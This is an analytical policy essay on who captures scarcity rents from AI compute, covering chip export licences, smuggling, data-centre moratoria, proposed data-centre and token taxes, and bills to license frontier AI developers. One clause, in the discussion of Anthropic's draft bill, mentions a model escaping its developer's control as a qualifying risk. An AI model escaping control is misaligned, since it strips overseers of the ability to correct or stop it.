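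The government set the percentage without an auction. Trump said he first asked for 20 per cent and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, bargained him down to 15. Taking a percentage also earns the government more money for every chip it lets out, which conflicts with its aim if it restricts chips for national security. New York City was in a similar position when it taxed the resale of taxi medallions.

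Critics say the payments are an export tax. The Constitution forbids Congress to tax exports, and in 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exporters because it depended on the value of the cargo rather than the services the ship used. A share of revenue is open to the same objection because it depends on the value of the sales. The 2018 law behind the export controls also bars the government from charging a fee to consider a licence application. The administration can reply that the companies agreed to pay. The companies are also the obvious plaintiffs, and they have little reason to challenge an arrangement that lets them sell.

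For the H200, the administration chose to collect the money through an import tariff instead. The licensing rule in the Federal Register (2026) contains no payment requirement, but it requires an independent laboratory to test samples of the chips in the United States before they go to China. Exports straight from a factory in Taiwan to China will still probably be refused, so the chips have to enter the United States first. In the same week, Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on imports of such chips. An import duty is probably easier to defend than an export tax, although a court might object that the chips are only passing through the country.

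The rule also caps the number of units of a chip that an exporter may send to China at half the number it has shipped to customers in the United States. A chipmaker that has sold 10,000 units there can therefore send up to 5,000 to China, while one that has sold a million can send up to 500,000. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out on 15 January 2026. A new company whose first product arrived a month later could not use this route, even if its chip was weaker than the H200.

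By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). At an assumed $30,000 each, those chips would have brought in $26 billion, of which the government would have received $6.6 billion. But none had shipped by that date. In July a Commerce official described H200 exports as "minimal", and Nvidia has since stopped selling the chip to China.

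The Chinese government had discouraged companies from buying American chips, which made the American licences much less valuable. Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October 2026, but it has told investors to expect no revenue from China.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Where chips cannot be sold legally, the black-market premium roughly measures the scarcity rent. It usually overstates the rent, because the buyer also pays for the smuggler's costs and risk of prison.

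In June 2023 Reuters found sellers in Shenzhen quoting about $20,000 for an A100, an Nvidia chip that normally cost half as much. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that servers with eight of the newer B200 chips were selling in China for 3 million to 3.5 million yuan, about 50 per cent above the American price. Both figures came from dealers in an illegal trade, and large customers may have paid different prices.

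Rental prices suggest that the scarcity rent on older chips is much smaller. In September 2024 the *Financial Times* found small Chinese cloud companies charging about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, while comparable American companies charged about $10. Either enough A100s had reached China to meet demand, or their owners had bought too many and were renting them out at a loss. The premium therefore seems to apply mainly to the newest chips, and it can disappear within a couple of years.

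If Nvidia sells a chip at its normal price to a company in Singapore, which then sends it to China, the middlemen keep the premium the Chinese buyer pays. Nvidia still gains a sale, so it may be less eager than the government to find out where the chip went.

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could also generally rent chips legally at a data centre outside China, such as one in Malaysia. The data centre's owner, rather than a smuggler, could then charge extra for access. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the new rule requires a licence if a supplier knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of TPP to a company headquartered in China. That is only about 760 chips of the kind used for the Diffusion Rule's ceilings. The requirement can also apply to chips already installed if their owner later starts renting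 them to such a customer.

The difference between renting and smuggling matters in the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed* cites Bloomberg's finding that the company bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and reportedly rented much of it to Alibaba. US officials suspect that some of the chips went to China. In November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, so they need a licence to buy American technology and will probably not get one. Commerce cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting chips, as Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The Justice Department has opened a criminal investigation but has not charged the company.

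### First call for American buyers

American companies that buy chips may want stricter export limits than the companies that sell them do. In 2025 Senator Jim Banks proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer their advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. Microsoft publicly supported the bill, and Amazon and Anthropic reportedly supported it too. Nvidia led the lobbying against it, with help from the White House, and Congress left it out of that year's defence bill, as Eastland recounts in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Banks later told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the bill.

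Suppose Nvidia has a million chips. American customers would buy all of them at $30,000 each, and Chinese customers would buy 200,000 at $40,000 each. If Nvidia can choose its buyers, it sells 200,000 chips to China and earns an extra $2 billion. If American customers have the right to buy first at $30,000, they get all the chips and Nvidia loses the extra $2 billion. That right is worth much less if Nvidia can set a price that most American buyers will refuse, so the terms of the offer matter as much as the order in which Nvidia serves customers.

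A law that gives American buyers first call on AI chips would put them ahead of foreign buyers but would not rank them against each other. A small American cloud company would have the same right as Microsoft. In a severe shortage, chipmakers would still have to decide which American orders to fill first, and large customers that commit years ahead would have an advantage.

A weaker version of the GAIN AI Act became policy a month after the Act failed. Under the H200 rule, an exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any American order or take factory capacity from similar or better chips for American customers. The exporter makes this judgment itself but must send BIS supporting data. Huang told senators on 3 December 2026 that the most advanced chips should go to American companies, and said he didn't know the details of Banks's old bill.

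### The 2026 defence bill

By early December 2026, congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairmen had agreed to attach three more chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's sources. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, and negotiators had not yet released its final text.

The AI Overwatch Act, also from Banks, would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, one step above the H200, for at least 18 months. Lau and colleagues describe a November draft that would have made a ban on the most advanced chips permanent. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way to track their location or inventory. The Match Act would push allied countries to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China and would direct the administration to impose American controls on those countries' companies after a period of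 negotiation.

The bills have support from both parties. The White House added language to the AI Overwatch Act about Chinese access to chips in foreign data centres, but had not endorsed the bills by mid-November, as The Korea Times reported in *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chipmakers, called the tracking technology "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia had raised similar objections, but at the end of November it announced it would require some foreign cloud customers to use its own tracking software. If Congress makes tracking compulsory, Nvidia can spread the cost over far more chips than a small competitor can.

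Under an export ban, no American company has a licence to profit from, but Chinese chipmakers can benefit because they face less competition and can charge more. American carmakers benefited in the same way when Japan limited its car exports. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman who voted in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the export rules for weapons says that foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He fears the same will happen with chips. Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

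Those figures don't separate the effect of American controls from Beijing's pressure to buy Chinese or the general growth in demand for AI. The controls also make it harder for Huawei to expand, because its manufacturers need foreign equipment. The Match Act is meant to tighten that constraint, at some cost to the equipment makers. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto silicon, expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. An earlier version of the bill would have stopped ASML's engineers from servicing restricted machines already there, but the current one lets them continue with American permission.

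## Limits on new data centres and the taxes proposed beside them

An AI company that can legally buy chips still needs a building with enough electricity to run them. In 2026, Texas paused approvals for new data centres on its grid, and voters in dozens of American towns restricted or banned them. Several senators also proposed taxing data-centre revenue. A limit on new sites makes existing ones more valuable, and a tax could take back some of the increase.

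### The Texas pause and the November votes

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to join the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), and stopped approvals until the audit was finished. According to *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026), companies had asked to connect 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record peak demand. About 90 per cent of that was for data centres.

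The order didn't affect data centres that were already running. According to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), it probably also didn't apply to about 50 counties outside ERCOT's region, or to sites that generate all their own power. The exemption for self-powered sites favoured companies rich enough to build a power station. Abbott narrowed it in September by telling the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data-centre projects, including the air permits that gas-fired generators need.

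The regulator resumed issuing permits in mid-November. Its first permit after the pause appears to have gone to SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, for a $24 billion project, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that ERCOT planned to finish the grid audit by 10 December. But Abbott lost his re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised her own moratorium when she takes office in January.

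Most of the local limits came from ballots. By mid-November voters had favoured limits in 52 of 53 local measures, according to Ballotpedia figures cited in Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026). Few were complete bans. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) describes caps on a site's power demand, typically 25 megawatts, temporary moratoria, and requirements for public consent. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) lists only about six outright bans, although its title suggests more. One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on sites that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, unless voters reverse it.

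Residents worried about electricity bills, water and noise pushed for the limits on new data centres. Some data-centre owners will profit from the limits, but this is not regulatory capture, because the owners didn't ask for them.

### Existing sites and places in the queue

A ban on new sites that spares existing ones is a form of grandfathering, in which having an existing building serves as the permit. The National Law Review article on the ballots cites early market commentary that operating and fully approved sites are gaining value because they face less new competition. It advises developers to check whether state law protects approvals they already have ("vested rights"), since a ban may make a protected approval much more valuable.

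These permits differ from emission permits in two ways. An owner can't sell the right to operate separately from the site, so a company that could make better use of it has to buy or rent the whole building. The new limits also mostly cap megawatts rather than compute. If a new generation of chips does twice as much work for the same electricity, the owner of an existing site can double its compute without anyone's permission. Japanese carmakers responded similarly to a limit on the number of cars they could export, by sending better ones.

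How much a site gains depends on where else companies can build. If one county bans data centres and a site in the next county adds only 10 cents to the cost of a chip-hour, the owner in the first county can charge at most 10 cents more. Dozens of scattered bans may therefore create little rent nationally. The AI Data Center Moratorium Act, a bill in Congress, would pause construction of large AI data centres nationwide until federal safeguards are in place. The nearest alternative would then be a foreign site, so the rent could be much larger.

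An unbuilt project can also hold a valuable place in the queue for electricity. Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) explains how ERCOT planned to sort requests of 75 megawatts or more. Projects that ERCOT had already studied sufficiently would come first, followed by those it would study in the current group, called Batch Zero. The rest would wait for a later study. A company near the front can start earning money sooner than a newcomer, even if the newcomer would pay more for the same electricity.

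Most projects had to put up $50,000 per megawatt to join Batch Zero, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). That comes to $15 million for a 300-megawatt campus. *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) reports an estimate by the research firm BNEF that the audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts of data centres and cost projects up to $15 billion. If that cost falls on the same projects, it is up to about $300,000 per megawatt, or six times the deposit. A place that avoided the delay could be worth that much to a developer with chips on order.

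Cheap places in the queue for a grid connection attract speculators. *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) quotes the chairman of the state's utility commission as saying that "a lot of that load will not actually come here." A Texas law passed in 2025 requires applicants to prove that they control a site and to disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in the state. The FCC's lotteries for mobile phone licences also attracted speculators.

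Deposits discourage this, but their effect also depends on the refund rules. Under draft Texas rules, a project that withdrew would pay the utility's costs and get back only 20 per cent of its remaining security. A low refund discourages speculators from joining the queue, but it also gives those who have already paid a reason to stay. The state may allow larger refunds because it wants the queue to shrink.

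### Which supplier collects the rent

Running an AI model takes chips, memory, a data centre with electricity, and usually a cloud company that rents out the finished service. When compute is scarce, customers will pay more, and most of the extra money goes to whichever of these suppliers or the model developers is scarcest and can't expand.

In the compute market from the first section, supply costs $2 a chip-hour and buyers pay $4 when only 120 billion hours are available. Suppose there are enough chips for 120 billion hours and enough data-centre space for 130 billion. Data-centre owners compete to fill their empty space, so they earn nothing extra, and chipmakers can raise their prices until they collect the whole $240 billion difference between what buyers pay and what supply costs. A law limiting data-centre space to 130 billion hours would have no effect that year, because there are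 only enough chips for 120 billion.

If chip production then grew to 150 billion hours, the law would start to restrict supply. The price would fall to $3.50 and the rent to $195 billion, but site owners would collect the rent because there would be more chips than places to put them. That assumes chipmakers compete with one another. Nvidia has few close rivals, so it could probably keep its prices high and take a good part of the rent even when sites were scarce.

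Garicano and Saa-Requejo write in *Three theses on AI value capture* that chips were the tightest constraint in early 2026. They cite an estimate that AI chips used 9 per cent of the output of N3, an advanced production process at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, in 2025, and would use 60 per cent in 2026 and 90 per cent in 2027. They conclude that the rent is going to TSMC, Nvidia and the three large memory makers (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron).

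These suppliers ration their products instead of raising prices enough to match demand to supply. Garicano and Saa-Requejo think the suppliers are holding prices down to build a bigger market for later. If so, some of the rent goes to the buyers who get an allocation, because they pay less than the chips are worth. Those buyers are mostly large cloud companies with multi-year contracts that a new company couldn't get quickly. A shortage can therefore give incumbents an advantage even without a legal limit.

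Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect model developers to do worse, since customers can easily switch models and cheap open-weight models limit what anyone can charge. They compare the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $25 per million output tokens (words or parts of words), with the $1.15 charged for MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese model. Anthropic told investors to expect its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, but the forecast of about $559 million was only 5 per cent of expected revenue.

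One reader of their essay replied that independent tests show Chinese open models falling further behind the frontier. If that continues, developers with the best models could pass more of the cost of scarce compute on to their customers. A developer that also owned data centres would then gain from a limit on new sites, while a rival that rented all its compute would pay more.

### Rental prices in 2026

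Renting one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips cost $4.08 an hour in March 2026, up from $2.75 two months earlier, according to the investor Tunguz (2026). An owner who had bought chips before the rise and rented them out at the new price all year would earn about $11,650 more per chip than at the old price. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, raised its prices by 20 per cent and lengthened its minimum contract from one year to three. OpenAI's finance chief said the company was giving up some projects for lack of compute.

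The Texas pause and the November votes can't have caused that increase, because they came months later. It looks like the result of an ordinary shortage, in which demand grew faster than factories could make chips. Prices may stay high for a while, but high prices also give anyone who can increase supply a reason to do so. A legal limit on sites prevents that response while the limit is in force.

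The two causes should also affect different prices. A chip shortage raises the price of chips and leaves data-centre owners with empty space. A limit on sites raises the rent on powered buildings and makes chips cheaper, because some have nowhere to run. The only evidence of the second pattern so far is the market commentary after the November votes, which is weak and very recent.

Three-year contracts make prices harder to interpret. A customer who signed at $4.08 keeps paying that price even if the market price falls back to $2.75, so CoreWeave could keep collecting shortage prices after the shortage ended. The contracts also shut out start-ups that can't promise three years of payments.

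### Taxes on data-centre revenue

A town can keep some of the scarcity rent from data centres by charging for permission to build them, but if it bans new ones, any rent goes to the owners of existing ones. President Trump made roughly this argument in November when he urged communities to "make them pay you", according to WOKV's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries will*. Virginia has put a tax on the electricity data centres use but kept their exemption from sales tax on equipment, according to TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026).

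The most detailed federal plan comes from Senator Ron Wyden, who will chair the Senate's tax-writing committee in 2027. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) suggests that operators pay an excise at a "low single-digit rate" on their data centres' gross receipts. The tax would exempt small local operators unless they sold to a hyperscaler, a giant cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft. The plan would also end several tax breaks for new data centres, including the immediate deduction of equipment costs.

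Wyden's plan also has some grandfathering. If a fifth of a data centre's assets, by cost, dates from before 2024, the tax falls by a fifth. The largest companies don't get this reduction, and they can't avoid the tax by using their own compute and recording no sales. For any operator with more than, say, $25 billion of data-centre assets, the government would estimate a site's minimum receipts as its costs plus a normal profit.

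A later draft bill leaves the tax rate blank but requires a higher one for data centres that hyperscalers use, as Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026) explains. A fairly small company that rents its data centre to Microsoft could therefore face the higher rate. Senator Ruben Gallego has proposed a 10 per cent tax on data-centre revenue. Mayer Brown thinks neither proposal is likely to pass alone, but Congress could add a data-centre tax to a larger bill that needs revenue.

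Michel (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, makes the main case against such taxes in *Senator Wyden’s AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100*. His example is a data centre with $220 million in revenue and a pre-tax profit of $33 million, or 15 per cent. A 3 per cent tax on revenue would take $6.6 million, a fifth of the profit. In Santa Clara County, California, existing taxes would already take 80 per cent of the profit, so adding the 3 per cent tax would leave nothing. Gallego's rate would take $22 million, two-thirds of the profit.

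The share of profit taken by the tax is the tax rate divided by the profit margin. A rate of 3 per cent of revenue takes 10 per cent of the profit of a company with a 30 per cent margin and 30 per cent of the profit of one with a 10 per cent margin. Michel therefore argues that a tax aimed at the largest companies would fall hardest on weaker ones, if the largest are also the most profitable. The higher rate for hyperscalers partly addresses this problem, but it doesn't help medium-sized cloud companies with thin margins, which are too big for the small-operator exemption.

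Michel's figures also assume that operators can't raise their prices. With no limit on supply, a tax on every operator would make some of them stop building until prices rose, so customers would pay much of the tax. With a limit, operators would already be charging as much as buyers will pay, so they couldn't raise prices to cover the tax.

Other objections concern fairness between businesses. The Cato Institute notes that Wyden's draft would stop privately held property trusts from buying large data centres on favourable tax terms, while trusts listed on a stock exchange could still do so. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, supports the plan and wants to make sure hyperscalers can't use the exemption for small operators.

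In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, Gordon and Patel criticise politicians for choosing a tax before deciding what it is for. The purpose matters because a tax meant to slow AI has to reduce the amount of compute people use, while one meant to collect scarcity rent works best if it leaves that amount unchanged. Patel also co-wrote Brookings' *Taxing artificial intelligence* (2026) with Aparna Mathur.

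### Taxes on tokens

A token tax would charge for what a model processes or produces instead of for the data centre. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists it among the taxes that AI companies and their business customers would pay.

A token tax's effect on competition depends on whether it is a fixed amount or a percentage of the price. Suppose the government charged $1 per million output tokens. If developers passed this on, the price of MiniMax M2.5 would rise 87 per cent, from $1.15 to $2.15, but the price of Claude Opus 4.6 would rise only 4 per cent, from $25 to $26. The fixed tax would protect expensive frontier models from cheaper rivals. A percentage tax would leave the ratio between the two prices unchanged.

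A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers sells no tokens, so the government would struggle to collect a token tax from it. If many customers moved to such models to avoid the tax, small developers that sell access to their own models would probably lose sales along with large ones. Tokens are also a poor measure of compute, since a large model uses much more compute per token than a small one, and training a model produces no tokens for sale.

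### Why firms prefer quotas to taxes

Buchanan and Tullock argue in *Polluters' Profits and Political Response* (1975) that regulated firms prefer quotas to taxes. They consider a competitive industry whose output the government wants to reduce. Under a tax, existing firms lose money until enough of them leave that the price rises to cover both cost and tax. A quota on each firm also raises the price, but the firms pay no tax, so they can profit as a cartel would, provided that no new firms can enter.

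The difference can be large in the compute market. Suppose 160 firms each sell 1 billion hours a year at the uncapped price of $2 an hour, of which $1 covers running the chips and $1 covers chips and buildings they have already bought. If the government imposes a tax of $2 an hour, firms will keep selling as long as the price covers the tax and the running cost, a total of $3. The price rises to $3, and total sales fall from 160 billion hours to 140 billion. Nothing is left to pay for the chips and buildings, so each firm loses an average of $1 billion a year.

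With a quota, each firm may sell three-quarters of what it sold before, and the price rises to $4. A firm takes in $3 billion, spends $750 million on running its chips and $1 billion on what it has already bought, and makes $1.25 billion. Under the tax, the price will also reach $4 once enough old equipment has worn out and total sales have fallen to 120 billion hours. The remaining firms will then earn an ordinary profit. But today's owners bear the losses until then, and they are the ones lobbying when the government chooses between the tax and the quota.

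The public would gain from the tax revenue, but Buchanan and Tullock pointed out that each person's share is too small to be worth fighting for. The firms in the industry are fewer and care much more about the outcome, so Buchanan and Tullock expected governments to choose quotas more often than the public interest would justify.

AI companies have mostly fought limits on new data centres, even though a moratorium looks like the quota that incumbents should want under Buchanan and Tullock's theory, since it cuts supply and keeps newcomers out. The firms in that theory already own all the plant they need, while the hyperscalers are on course to spend about $700 billion on data centres in 2026 alone. A ban on new sites threatens their planned sites, which may be worth more to them than the scarcity rent on their old ones. Landlords with full buildings and no plans to expand fit the theory better.

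Companies also have to choose between accepting conditions and facing a freeze. *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards* (Patel, 2026) reports that Skybox Datacenters, the bitcoin miner Mara and other operators agreed to standards that Abbott had set for Texas data centres. Large operators may hope that smaller rivals will find the standards harder to meet, but any operator held up by an open-ended pause had a good reason to cooperate regardless.

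### Adding a tax to a cap

A government can combine a quota with a tax. Suppose it caps compute at 120 billion chip-hours, gives the permits away and taxes each hour at $1. Buyers still want exactly 120 billion hours at $4, so a supplier that charged $5 would lose its customers. Suppliers were making $2 an hour above cost and now keep $1. The treasury collects $120 billion of the $240 billion rent, and neither the price nor the quantity changes.

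| Tax per hour | Price | Hours sold (billion) | Treasury ($ billion) | Permit holders ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $4 | 120 | 0 | 240 |
| $1 | $4 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| $2 | $4 | 120 | 240 | 0 |
| $3 | $5 | 100 | 300 | 0 |

The result depends above all on the cap still binding after the tax. A $3 tax exceeds the $2 rent, so suppliers must raise the price to $5 to cover their costs, and buyers cut back to 100 billion hours. If demand falls so that buyers would pay only $2.50 for the last of the 120 billion hours, even a $1 tax pushes the price up to $3 and sales down to 110 billion.

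The tax must also cover the same compute as the cap. A federal tax on all American data centres would take rent from owners where limits had made sites scarce, but elsewhere it would only raise the cost of building. The tax also has to cover compute that companies use themselves, which is why Wyden's plan estimates receipts for the largest operators.

The effect of a charge also depends on suppliers' costs. A supplier that spends $3.50 an hour makes only 50 cents at a price of $4, so it would stop selling if it had to pay a $1 charge. Total supply would stay at 120 billion hours only if that supplier could sell its permits to one with lower costs. An old data centre can't easily transfer its right to operate to a better site, so adding a tax to a moratorium might shut some sites without letting others replace them.

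A tax on data centres can reach the rent even if chipmakers are collecting it. The tax lowers what operators will pay for chips, and if chip production can't easily change, chipmakers will have to accept the lower price. But an operator that has already agreed to buy chips at a fixed price would pay the tax itself until the contract ended.

The rates now under discussion would take only a small part of a rent this large. At $4 an hour, a 3 per cent tax on receipts takes 12 cents, or $14.4 billion in total, and Gallego's 10 per cent takes $48 billion. A receipts tax would need to be 25 per cent to raise as much as the $1 tax.

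A tax also changes the cap that permit holders would lobby for. Without one, companies that sell compute earn most at a cap of 80 billion hours, and moving there from 120 billion would gain them $80 billion a year. The $1-an-hour tax raises their costs, so their best cap falls to 70 billion hours and the gain from moving to it rises to $125 billion. They would have more reason to press for a tighter limit, even though they were collecting less rent. A tax that took half of the rent, instead of a fixed sum per hour, would leave their preferred cap at 80 billion hours and cut the gain to $40 billion. But the government would need to know each supplier's costs to collect it, and suppliers would have an incentive to exaggerate them.

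## Bills to license frontier AI developers

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license any AI project above a certain scale of capabilities, which could revoke the licence of a developer that broke its safety standards. He added that the rules shouldn't slow down start-ups or open-source projects. But OpenAI already led the market, and critics accused him of asking for protection from competitors. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval to release a powerful model would be "disastrous".

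By December 2026 members of Congress had put forward five proposals for controlling frontier developers, and Anthropic had circulated a sixth. As far as their published terms show, none would fix the number of developers, so a licence wouldn't automatically be scarce the way a taxi medallion is. An official with the power to refuse licences could still make them scarce, and the cost of complying might keep small companies out even if the official refused nobody.

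### The six proposals

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is a full licensing scheme that would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on private verifiers, although the government could block a dangerous model. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the bill's July version as "a visibility bill at heart".

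Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities in most fields or could disempower humanity. Their bill would also pause work on other advanced models until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Developers would have to submit plans before starting work and get final approval before releasing a model to the public (Roll Call, 2026, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*).

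Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act is still a framework without bill text. Congress would approve AI companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new authority would approve the rest, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, doesn't require a licence. The Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

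| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Number of licences | Size threshold for firms | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Releasing an advanced model | New Commerce regulator | Not fixed | None reported | None reported |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Using or releasing a frontier model | Commerce Department | No licence, but a power to block | None reported | Not applicable |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Developing frontier models | Commerce Department | No licence, but a power to block | Extra duties for "very large" developers in the July version | Not applicable |
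| Sanders–Casar bill | Training with at least 10²⁵ operations | New Department of AI | Not fixed, but no new models during the pause | None reported | None reported, but the department can withdraw a charter |
| Jayapal's framework | Being an "AI company", which it doesn't define | Congress or a new authority | Not fixed | $1 billion valuation decides who approves | 10 years |
| Anthropic's draft | Training very large models | Federal judge | No licence | $500 million AI revenue or $1 billion AI research spending | Not applicable |

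None of these proposals is close to becoming law. An executive order from President Trump rules out mandatory licensing of new models (The Standard, *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*). Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and Sanders plans to revive his bill then, but Trump could veto whatever they pass.

Anthropic's position has also changed since October. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would let the government block unsafe models. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he also raised the possibility of a 60- to 90-day wait before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor.

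### Where permission could become scarce

A pause would protect the best models already on sale from new competitors. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered model during the pause, or deploy one that wasn't already released. The owners of released models would still compete with each other, though, and they would have spare chips. A company that had been using half its compute for training and half for serving customers could use all of it for customers and double the amount it sold, so prices might well fall for a while.

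A leader would gain more from having its lead protected, because a rival six months behind would stay behind. The pause has no fixed end date, so the leader would benefit from every extra month the new department took to hire its staff.

The permanent ban caps capabilities, which would stop the leaders first and let others catch up. An early summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower cap than the bill does. It covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, while the bill covers only systems that surpass it. A regulator could have used the earlier wording against models that incumbents already sell.

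The clause that comes closest to a quota is in the SAFE AI Act draft, and would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, make companies observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". Suppose CAISI let every developer increase its compute by 50 per cent a year. A leader with 100 units would have 225 after two years, and a follower with 20 would have 45. The gap would grow from 80 units to 180, and the follower couldn't close it by spending more. If CAISI instead set one ceiling of 150 units for all developers, the follower could catch up.

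Growth limits would therefore preserve today's ranking of developers. Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, so developers would also have a reason to build as much as possible before then. CAISI could avoid much of this by limiting growth only for companies above a certain size, which are also likely to pose the greatest danger.

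Under the MONITOR Act, the scarce resource could be the regulator's time. If a new model would earn $200 million a month above its running costs, getting approval three months earlier would be worth up to $600 million. A deadline after which developers could release untested models would limit this rent. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, discusses a framework in which CAISI would have to test models before release, but developers could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Developers would not pay much for a better place in that queue. But the institute warns that the testing requirement would have real force only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up.

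The FRONTIER Act could create a rent for the private organisations that check the largest AI developers' work, rather than for the developers. The government would license these organisations under the July version, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). If only three qualified, developers would have to pay whatever they charged. Anthropic's draft avoids that shortage by letting evaluators certify themselves. The lawyer Charlie Bullock objects that auditors would then compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available", as quoted in Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026).

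Jayapal's charters could be the scarcest of all, because Congress passes few laws and any member with influence over the calendar could hold up a company's approval. Her model is the oversight of national banks, but a federal agency approves those banks, not Congress. New York's legislature used to charter banks one at a time, and *Bank Chartering and Political Corruption in Antebellum New York* (2006), by the economic historian Howard Bodenhorn, describes how politicians gave charters to their allies. In 1838 the state passed a law that opened banking to anyone who met set conditions.

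But her framework would hardly favor the incumbents. A company could own AI systems or AI infrastructure but not both, so Google, Amazon and Microsoft would have to split up to stay in the business. The ten-year term would also limit a charter's value, unless renewal became routine.

### Fixed costs for large and small developers

Even if every applicant gets a licence, a small company may not be able to afford to meet the conditions. Suppose testing, security, lawyers and reports cost $50 million a year whatever a developer's size. A company with annual revenue of $65 billion would spend less than 0.1 per cent of it on these requirements, while one with $100 million would spend half.

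These percentages can mislead, because investors rather than customers pay for most of a young AI company's development. Comparing the $50 million with the cost of building a model is more useful. If a frontier model costs $1 billion to train, the licence adds 5 per cent, which is unlikely to deter an investor who is willing to put up the $1 billion.

At the Sanders–Casar threshold of 10²⁵ operations, however, the licence would cost almost four times as much as the final training run. An Nvidia Blackwell chip running at 40 per cent of its rated speed does roughly 9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so reaching the threshold would take about 3 million chip-hours. At the March 2026 rental price of $4.08 an hour, that would cost around $13 million.

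A threshold that low would cover companies that are far from the frontier. The research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ operations by mid-2025. The secretary of the new department would adjust the threshold every year, but if it stayed the same while computing got cheaper, the bill would cover smaller and smaller companies.

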